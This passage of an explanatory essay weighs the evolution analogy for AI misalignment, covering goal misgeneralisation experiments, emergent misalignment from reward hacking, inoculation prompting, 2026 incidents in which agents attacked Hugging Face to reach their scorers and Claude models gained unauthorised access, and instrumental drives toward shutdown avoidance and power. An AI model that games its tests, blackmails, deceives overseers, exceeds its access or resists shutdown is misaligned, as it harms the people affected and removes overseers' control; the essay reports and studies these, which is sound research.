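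A commenter on Pope's post replied that the AI industry might meet these conditions. Companies constantly start new training runs, some with objectives that don't involve human values. The industry then copies whatever does well on benchmarks, which is a very slow outer loop. And some companies will not test a system thoroughly until its training has finished. This is a reasonable description, but the industry lacks the feature that Pope's explanation mostly depends on. AI companies reuse code, data and published results, so they don't have a huge stock of lost learning that a new invention could suddenly save.

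The same commenter suggested another way a sudden jump could happen. AlphaZero, a board-game program, kept improving by playing against itself, and mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. The language models of 2023 could not improve in this way, and the first method that let them do so might bring very fast progress. Another commenter replied that developers had simply found it cheaper to use more data, and that he saw no reason to expect a larger jump from such a method than from any other new algorithm. Developers have since trained models extensively on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, and the resulting improvement has so far come over many releases.

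Pope himself thinks AI progress could speed up sharply, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects these speedups to be less abrupt than the human one. His explanation also depends on how much culture other animals have, which biologists dispute. He goes too far when he concludes that nobody should cite evolution in forecasts of AI development "for anything", because rejecting every analogy between things with different mechanisms would mean rejecting almost all analogies.

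### What people learn to want in one lifetime

Explaining why human abilities grew so fast does not explain why our drives diverged from fitness, and Pope has a separate argument about that. He rejects the common description of humans as a system that was trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities, because each child's brain learns afresh from the world around it. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are therefore two systems trained on different data, and it is unsurprising that they behave differently.

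This is right about wants that people mostly learn, such as wanting a particular job, but less convincing for wants that the genome specifies almost completely. For example, newborns like sugar before they have eaten any. That liking evolved in one environment and now operates in another, which is the kind of distribution shift the original argument describes.

Even if we accept Byrnes's match and compare training with a human life, people's goals still differ from the signal that shaped them. The closest thing to a training objective within a lifetime is reward in the brain, and people do not simply pursue it. Most people who have never taken heroin do not want to try it, even if they believe it would feel wonderful. Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but kill a member of their family. Most people would refuse to press it because they have come to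 value the family member, not just the good feelings associated with that person.

Comparing AI training to learning within a human lifetime still supports a milder forecast than comparing it to evolution. People's values are usually connected in understandable ways to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to get rid of them. But this offers little reassurance to a developer who hopes an AI will want exactly what its reward measures. Byrnes also expects very difficult problems with inner misalignment, whichever biological analogy is right.

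Pope favours evidence from lifetimes partly because there is much more of it, as humans evolved once but billions of people have grown up. These people are not independent tests, though, because nearly all of them inherited similar reward systems. A snake with human intelligence, raised by a human family, would probably value very different things from its human siblings. We can learn from human lives how one kind of reward system works in many surroundings, but AI developers are writing other kinds.

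### How much can a genome specify?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" in 2019 for the fact that a genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each has one of four values, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

The brain has very roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A complete list would therefore need

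10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans* has no such problem. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a full list would need fewer than 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

The human genome cannot store instructions for every situation a person might meet, so it has to rely on general rules for growing a brain. But lack of space does not by itself explain why we have no simple desire for genetic fitness. Its 750 megabytes could hold hundreds of novels, and "have as many grandchildren as possible" is one short phrase. The harder problem, as with the concept of nutrition, is connecting reward to an idea that each brain has yet to learn and may store differently.

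A short code can also specify a capable network. In 2024 Zador and his colleagues compressed the weights of several artificial networks by orders of magnitude into short codes. The networks expanded from these codes performed nearly as well on some tasks as fully trained ones, before any further learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's limited capacity made people kinder. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, they argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a few genes could not encode a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people really care about their friends were a simpler way to get the same result. A network trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary. The network could learn to sound friendly in every situation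 its training covers without caring about anyone. Real friendship was far from inevitable even among animals, since lions, for example, routinely kill the cubs of other males.

Optimists have replied that an AI would face pressures like those that shaped us, because its mind would have limits and it would live among people who treat it better if they can trust it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* dismisses this as wishful thinking about where human niceness came from.

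The friendship argument is a good reason not to assume that training in human-like conditions would produce human-like virtues, but it doesn't show that a network will have some other single goal instead. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the language models of 2024 were enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 126 layers with about four steps in each, so it takes at most about 500 steps in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A collection of patterns like this is unlikely to pursue one strange goal to an extreme. Yudkowsky and Soares added in August 2025 that newer models seemed less shallow, and models that reason in writing can take many more steps. Their worry is therefore more plausible for more capable systems.

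### Bits per generation and updates per run

Natural selection also accumulates information slowly. If each couple has eight children and two survive to become parents, selection keeps one child in four, which supplies at most log₂ 4, or two, bits of information per generation. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations of 25 years. At two bits each, those generations supply at most 480,000 bits, or 60 kilobytes, about the size of 10,000 words of plain text.

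Yudkowsky and Soares likewise put the rate at a few bits per generation. But the physicist David MacKay showed that in a simple model of a sexually reproducing population, the rate can reach roughly the square root of the genome's size, or about 55,000 bits per generation for 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Real populations probably fall far short of this, because much of the human genome seems to have little effect on survival.

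Training is much faster by either estimate. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, in roughly a million updates, each of which could change all 405 billion weights. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of this general type can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate the model could hold about 180 gigabytes, or about 240 times the capacity of the human genome.

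The difference in feedback between training and natural selection is clearest in pretraining, where the model receives the correct answer after every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may work through a long task and get only a signal of success or failure, which carries at most one bit. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A single result after hours of work is somewhat like a count of surviving children, so the difference may shrink as developers train models on longer tasks, unless they also score the intermediate steps.

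More information also helps only if it distinguishes the intended goal from the alternatives. Another million mazes with red doors would not teach Hubinger's imagined agent whether its developers cared about doors or about redness.

### Can a mind want something it has no concept of?

Our ancestors did not know about genes, so they could not have wanted to spread them. Selection could not have favoured such a wish either, because it acts only on differences, and nobody cared about genetic fitness before heredity was understood. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and a trait is zero when everybody has the same value of the trait.

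Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that such a goal is hard to build in. Early humans could not have discovered DNA from anything they saw or heard, so the genome would have had to supply a complete model of it. Food and pain are much easier to specify, because humans can already sense them.

By the time developers train a language model to be honest, it has already been trained on huge numbers of sentences about honesty, lies, half-truths and tact, so later training can strengthen a concept the model already has. The suggestion that human motives went astray because they came before the relevant concepts therefore mostly doesn't apply to models that learn from text first and from rewards afterwards.

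Yudkowsky and Soares point out that understanding a concept is different from caring about it. They compare a language model to a person shut in a box who has to predict conversations between aliens. That person could learn what drunk aliens say without getting drunk. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that training a model on text about kindness makes it kind. But critics usually make the more modest claim that what the model learns from such text gives further training something suitable to work on.

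A more direct reply uses the example of grandchildren. Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, but they knew what a grandchild was. Someone who wanted only to have as many surviving grandchildren as possible would probably have high fitness, particularly today. Yet selection gave us a mixture of hunger, lust, curiosity, pride and love. Powerful people have rarely behaved as if descendants were their main goal. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares note that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Exceptions include the Moroccan sultan Ismail, who reportedly had several hundred.

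This shows that having the concept is not enough. It may not show much more, because a desire for grandchildren would have been hard for evolution to install and hard for our ancestors to use. People can learn from a meal within the hour, but a grandchild may arrive 40 years after the decisions that led to it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* accepts as reasonable the view that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, since selection would probably have made it already. A developer, by contrast, can reward an honest answer immediately, and can do so thousands of times a day.

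Selection may also be unfinished. *On Evolved Values* predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply want more descendants, on the grounds that a general goal works in varied surroundings where a collection of habits may fail. If something similar happens in AI, longer and more varied training could bring a system's goal closer to its training objective. That would be good only if the objective was exactly what the developers wanted.

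Developers often cannot be sure that a model has learned the concepts they intended. Philosophers still argue over some of the concepts developers care about most, such as fairness, and the text a model is trained on contains every side of the argument. A model could therefore learn a human idea of fairness that its developers would reject.

### Developers can intervene

Natural selection acts on what an animal does, so it affects two motives equally if they lead to the same behaviour. But AI developers can test a system in situations they expect it to meet, study its internal workings, and retrain it if they dislike what they find.

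Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book have often raised such differences. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book relied too heavily on evolution. Another response proposes selective breeding as a closer comparison for training. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can see how each dog behaves with children, cats and strangers before choosing which to breed, and usually gets dogs that are gentle in most homes. *The Selfish Machine* also considers domestication in asking whether AI development is truly Darwinian. Breeders still get results they did not want, such as bulldogs that struggle to breathe, and they have never had to breed an animal more intelligent than themselves.

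Foresight would have helped a designer who gave people a liking for sweetness, but she might well have failed to predict sucralose. Once she saw people drinking diet cola, she could have changed the next version of the drive within weeks, whereas selection would need many generations. That difference is large, but it depends on her noticing the problem and still being able to correct it.

Statistics gives an idea of how much testing can reveal. Suppose a system misbehaves in one situation in 1,000. The chance that 3,000 independent tests all miss it is

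(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so if all the tests go well, a developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. But at a rate of one in 10,000, a system that handles a billion requests will still misbehave 100,000 times. And the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will face. It says nothing about situations that nobody thought to include, or about a system that can tell when someone is testing it.

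Retraining can have a milder form of the problem that makes natural selection a poor guide to motives. If developers repeatedly change a system until it passes their tests, they are selecting for passing, and a system could pass because it has good motives or because it can recognise the tests. Developers can respond by keeping some tests out of training.

Pope thinks developers should measure how well safety methods still work as models become more capable, and can start now. They could pick any safety technique and any technique that makes models more capable, apply both, and check whether the second weakens the first. He lists eight safety techniques and eleven advances in capability, and expects no disastrous conflict between any pair. For example, the settings developers had found for training on human feedback might work less well after a change in the network's architecture, but ordinary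 engineering could fix this. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, which probably differs between architectures.

These experiments would be more useful than another argument about evolution, but they cannot fully answer Soares's argument because results from weaker models fit both his view and Pope's.

### Does the human case add anything?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has raised a different kind of objection. He suggests that it is odd to treat humans caring about more than their genes as bad news, because the opposite would have been worse. If evolution had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, we might expect, by analogy, that training would produce AI systems that care only about preserving their own weights. This would be terrifying, because such systems would have strong reasons to resist any change.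 Garfinkel admits that the argument feels a little sophistical to him and that he may not endorse it.

Garfinkel's puzzle comes partly from how he maps evolution onto AI training. If fitness corresponds to the training objective, a creature devoted to fitness corresponds to an AI devoted to its training score. But that AI could be dangerous too, since it might try to take control of the scoring. His logical point therefore still holds. If an observation is evidence for danger, its opposite has to be evidence against danger, so someone who would be equally worried by either result has learned nothing about the danger from the one we got.

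Garfinkel also thinks some observations about humans are mildly reassuring. Genes that made people avoid setting themselves on fire were more likely to survive, and people do want to avoid it. Most people also have a strong aversion to killing, even though, on high estimates, our average ancestor may have killed about a quarter of a person. But that aversion varies between people, gives way under strong enough incentives, and seems weaker for methods our ancestors never had, such as drone strikes. He gives human evolution a B-minus as a model for training AI systems not to murder anyone.

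One reply to him is that the real argument does not depend on evolution. Training requires certain behaviour in certain situations, and many different goals would produce that behaviour. Suppose developers train a system to answer truthfully, using questions whose answers they know. They might get a truthful system, or one that lies whenever they cannot check. Which one they get depends on what kinds of solution the learning method tends to find. The reply's author says the human example hardly matters once someone has understood this.

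That is mostly right, but the example is still a useful counterexample to the belief that selecting for something always produces a mind that wants it. It cannot support the bolder inference that *The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets out: evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AI systems will not want to minimise theirs.

If training an AI is enough like natural selection to support a forecast of disaster, the likeness should also help us predict less dramatic facts about neural networks. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some facts the analogy might predict. Attackers who craft inputs to fool a network usually stay ahead of those who defend it, which resembles the arms races common in nature. Language models learn within their prompts, much as evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime. But it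 is easy to find parallels for facts one already knows. The analogy would deserve more trust if somebody used it to predict a surprising result and an experiment confirmed it.

Language models are well suited to such experiments because researchers know far more about the data that shaped a model than about the conditions that shaped our ancestors. They can even create an "ancestral environment" by training a model further on chosen examples, then see how it behaves in different settings.

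## What goals do trained AI systems acquire?

Since at least 2021, researchers have run experiments in which they train a system, change its environment and record what it does. Where such results exist, they should count for more than human evolution as evidence, because using them doesn't require assuming that gradient descent resembles natural selection. Experimenters can also repeat the training with one condition changed. Most of the systems in these experiments are small, so forecasts about more capable ones still rely on a comparison, but it is between one neural network and another.

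An experiment illustrates the failure that people see in human evolution only if it produces a system that stays competent under new conditions and uses that competence for something other than its training objective. If a program merely breaks down when its surroundings change, we learn nothing about its goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to meet that standard. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. The layout changed from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles,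 but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used to train it. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare the explanation that an agent was heading for some goal with the explanation that it was only following fixed reactions. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was about 7 per cent for a path that went nowhere after the starting point had moved.

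The agents sometimes collected the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of new levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, since the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

The agents might also have been heading for the wall, rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. The system also had a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and guides the agent's training. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Two parts of one system had therefore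 learned different proxies, and neither was the coin. We should be careful about assuming that a trained system has a single goal.

Another of their experiments is closer to the human liking for sugar. An agent in a maze had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and it earned reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and every one was worth having. Then the researchers made keys plentiful, with twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, for example, three of the keys are useless, but the agent's drive to collect keys led it to waste time gathering all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

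Langosco and colleagues themselves compare AI training with evolution. They expect systems to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give feedback more often, just as animals eat more often than they reproduce. Their experiments show that artificial networks trained by gradient descent can learn such proxies, but not how often they do, because the researchers designed the training levels so that a proxy would work.

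### What decides which proxy a system learns

The failure in CoinRun was easy to reduce. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level. But the training levels have to vary in the right way. Thousands of different layouts had not helped, because the coin was at the end of the level in all of them.

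Developers also cannot assume that training will remove a proxy as soon as it starts to fail occasionally. Researchers trained some agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They trained others with the cheese anywhere within a larger area around that corner, so going to the corner did not always work. These agents still used location as a guide unless the area was quite large.

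When two features of a goal always occur together during training, the design of the network partly determines which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had mainly learned the colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects such as red crosses and blue rings, and shape influenced these agents more than colour did.

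Brown and Young tested whether a system's training history predicts what it will pursue later. They trained 12 agents on one goal object each, then trained copies of each agent on one of eight second goals, which gave another 96 agents. They put all 108 in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Many of the pairs included colours or shapes that the agents had never seen.

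To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B about 73 per cent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C about 88 per cent of the time. An agent with erratic preferences would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores on some pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in pairs they had left out. They were right 89.73 per cent of the time, although training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

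Agents also continued to value the first goal's features after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not share them. If both goals were red, the agents valued red more strongly and learned less about the second goal's shape. Reversing the order of training could change the result considerably. Language models also go through several stages of training, so their later stages may not simply replace what the earlier ones taught. But these agents were small networks in mazes eight squares wide, and nobody has shown that the same rules hold for language models.

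### When cheating spreads

The CoinRun agent lost reward by running past the coin, much as people who use contraceptives lose fitness. In reward hacking, the system instead earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a programming model asked for code that passes a set of tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by their effect on the score. A reward hacker scores well on its training objective as written, so the fault is in the objective.

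This kind of cheating can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, according to *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. The team gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, sabotage research on AI safety and pretend to share its developers' aims. Training had not rewarded any of these other behaviours. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats its main part.

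Jose and Stastny, who worked with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 103 programming problems. They made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then put these models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would detect misbehaving AI. In another, it worked for a trading firm and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also questioned the models in long conversations, and another AI system graded the results.

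The researchers averaged ten such measures into one score, where higher is worse. The score rose as the models began to cheat, and the five runs that ended in cheating scored between 0.25 and 0.36. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

This result does not closely resemble the human case. The training tasks offered no one to blackmail, so blackmail was not a proxy for passing programming tests and did not raise the model's score. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so training that encouraged cheating also encouraged the rest. Critics of the evolutionary analogy find it reassuring that language models acquire human concepts before they are trained with rewards. If this explanation is right, those concepts can also turn a fault that would have stayed small into a broader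 one.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

The Anthropic team stopped the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not become misaligned in other ways. In Jose and Stastny's version, models given such instructions cheated as much as the others, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

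*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains inoculation prompting as changing what the model associates with cheating. If a model cheats without permission and earns a reward, training may strengthen a general tendency to break rules. If the instructions permit cheating, the model can earn the same reward by following them, and the trigger for cheating is absent when those instructions are removed.

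Natural selection had no equivalent of this instruction. An animal that survives a famine by stealing food leaves the same number of offspring whether or not the theft was a special case, and explaining that it was could not affect the animal's genes. The instruction works on a model because the model already understands sentences about what is allowed. People also give each other such explanations. Children who learn to bluff at cards do not usually become liars, partly because someone has told them that bluffing is part of the game.

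Developers cannot yet rely on the method. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute also reproduced some of the spread from cheating to other behaviour but, as Jose and Stastny report, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. The instructions can make a model learn to cheat faster. Developers also have to know which bad behaviour their training might reward before they can write the instructions.

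Jose and Stastny tried to avoid that last problem by changing the model's beliefs in advance. They used AI to help write about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. A model trained on these documents spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own attempts. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than any of the five runs without them. If the documents had made no difference, the probability that those four runs would have the four highest scores would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8 per cent.

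The method did work when used to create a new association. The researchers trained a model on documents saying that AI systems which cheat on tests tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences more often when answering moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, such documents can add an association more easily than override one the model already has. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, and a larger or better-written collection of documents might do more. Even so, the experiment shows that developers can't judge how a model will respond to later training by asking it what it believes.

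### What were the agents in the 2026 incidents after?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators could read the reasoning the agents had written as they worked, which biologists cannot do for our ancestors. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why the agents took part in the attack.

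The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned wanting access to the program that would score their work, or information about it, and 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

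These agents are more like people who try to maximise their fitness than people who like sugar. They cared about the score itself and found new ways to pursue it, instead of repeating a habit that had worked in training. But that description does not fit all of their behaviour. Twenty-one of the 100 mentioned helping other agents, and some agents elsewhere in the incident gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done.

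The figures are also uncertain because another AI system sorted the motives, and METR did not have time to check its work carefully. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack, so the 100 were not a typical sample. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them.

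Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its own Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. It did find that they were reckless, continuing with the task even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

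Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. METR's figures call for the same caution because they also come from written reasoning. Another reason for caution about Anthropic's account is that the company was investigating its own products. It has agreed to let METR examine the incidents independently.

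If we take these findings at face value, the models pursued the task or its score and gave too little weight to everything else their developers wanted. These goals are less remote from the models' training than sucralose is from nutrition. One possible explanation is that finishing the task was nearly always the right thing to do in training, so the models had little practice at stopping. That would make "finish the task" a learned proxy for "do what the developers want", like moving right in CoinRun. But this is a guess, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning when it looked for one.

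### Can developers train the failures out?

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested in August 2026 how well training can correct faults developers already know about. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, and set AI agents to find training methods that would reduce each one. The agents proposed a method, trained a small language model with it for about half an hour, saw its scores on three to five public tests, and repeated this process for up to two days.

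The researchers measured progress on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model goes from 0.40 to 0.85 and a perfect score is 1, it has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75 per cent, of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that achieved nothing on one test would score zero overall.

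The agents succeeded on all ten faults without significantly reducing the models' general abilities. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

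This is the clearest case here of training working as intended, and it also supports the same lesson as CoinRun. The improvement carried over to other tests when the agents had worked on several different tests, but not when they had worked on only one.

The experiment does not show what happens with faults that nobody has learned to measure. The agents also developed their methods for models with only about two to seven billion weights, which were probably less able than the strongest systems to notice that they were being tested.

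Anthropic's work on its larger models suggests that training can help there too, though less completely. Adding exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

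## Will AI systems come to seek survival and power as animals do?

The agents in the 2026 incidents mostly acted to finish a task or pass a test. Nearly every animal tries to stay alive, and many fight over territory, mates and rank. Natural selection explains these drives well, because animals that ignored predators or let rivals take their food left few descendants.

Some people argue that AI systems will lack such drives unless somebody builds them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He sees intelligence as the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, which does not supply the goal itself. Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in their 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI systems did not have to survive natural selection and so did not need a survival instinct. In a passage quoted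 in *The Selfish Machine*, LeCun says that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". A chess program, for example, can beat any human player but does nothing to stop its opponent from shutting it down.

The argument fits language models less well. They learn from text by people, who did evolve, and much of that text is about characters who fear death or want power. A model that imitates people could imitate these motives too. Developers can train against them, but they cannot assume the model starts without them.

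### Survival as a means to something else

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a different reason to expect machines to protect themselves. He argued that, unless its designers took precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire more resources, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. It can't win games while it is off, and extra computing power helps it win more. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has reason to avoid being turned off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

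Suppose the robot earns one point for delivering a coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 points. Disabling the switch first would raise that to 1 point, so doing so is worthwhile if the effort takes less than 0.1 points off its score. Its designers could deduct 0.2 points for touching the switch, and the robot would then leave it alone. But it might still gain by locking the kitchen door, which the designers would also have to anticipate.

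Self-preservation of this kind lasts only as long as it serves the goal. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to resist being switched off. Fear in animals is more persistent. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that sheep and pigs still kick and bleat in distress, even though farmers have bred them for docility over thousands of years. He contrasts them with a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends parts of its body to diners, and suggests that AI developers might aim for that degree of submission. Even that cow would have reason to run from a wolf, because it couldn't feed the diners if the wolf killed it first.

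Critics reply that Omohundro's argument presupposes strong long-term goals. Boudry says that two equally intelligent systems could have completely different aims, or none at all. An essay published by Persuasion rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals". Omohundro's robot does not need to grow a goal, because its designers gave it one, but the objection about long-term goals is a good one. A system that produces one unit of work a day might have the option of instead spending 30 days acquiring computers that would double its output from then on. If the system discounts the future at a steady rate, this is worthwhile only when it values work done 30 days from now at more than half as much as work done today. A system that cares only about the question in front of it would not acquire the computers.

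Even a short task can give a system reason to take something it shouldn't, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. But a lasting pursuit of power makes sense only for a system whose goals extend far into the future and outweigh the rules it has learned. Businesses want agents that can carry out projects lasting months. Such an agent has to plan for the whole project, but it need not care what happens afterwards. Developers therefore have some choice about whether to build systems with the kind of goals to which Omohundro's argument applies.

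### Natural selection among AI systems

Zador and LeCun assume that natural selection plays no part in making AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it may come to dominate the process. Selection requires only the three conditions that Lewontin described, not DNA, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three. The systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different uses. New systems resemble earlier ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse designs and data that worked. And people copy some systems more than others. Web browsers have already evolved this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft then built a replacement for it on the technology underlying Chrome.

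Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an organism's or system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism or system intends to. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense. This parasite makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both, and then lives in the animal's liver. The definition is broad enough that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish too.

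His argument about competition concerns more dangerous traits. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the legal options and some illegal ones, so it will tend to make more money. Other companies then copy the rival or lose business. Checking an agent's work also costs money, so after months without a mistake, companies check less and give the agent access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. Agents that deceive their overseers or make themselves hard to switch off stay in use longer. If AI systems later design their own successors, people lose influence over the successors' traits, and many generations could pass in a few minutes.

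Selection can be fast even when the differences are small. Suppose two variants start with equal numbers of copies, and one multiplies by 1.10 a month and the other by 1.05. After 24 months the ratio between them is

(1.10 / 1.05)²⁴ ≈ 3.05

so the faster variant makes up about three-quarters of the total. After five years it outnumbers the other by about 16 to 1.

This calculation applies whatever makes one variant spread faster. The faster variant could be the more honest one, if that is what customers want. People can also reverse the result by withdrawing copies of the faster variant. If they withdraw 10 per cent each month, its numbers fall by 1 per cent a month, and after 24 months the slower variant outnumbers it by about four to one. Withdrawing more than about 4.5 per cent a month is enough to reduce the faster variant's share. Hendrycks's forecast therefore depends on whether people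 can recognise selfish systems and still control how many copies run.

### Dogs instead of wolves

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, published in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make them selfish. They point out that dogs met the same conditions during domestication, and most became friendly. People put down dogs that attacked them, or did not let those dogs breed. This is artificial selection, in which a breeder or developer decides which variants to copy. Blind competition tends to favour selfishness, but a breeder gets roughly the traits she selects for, which can include aggression, as in some fighting breeds.

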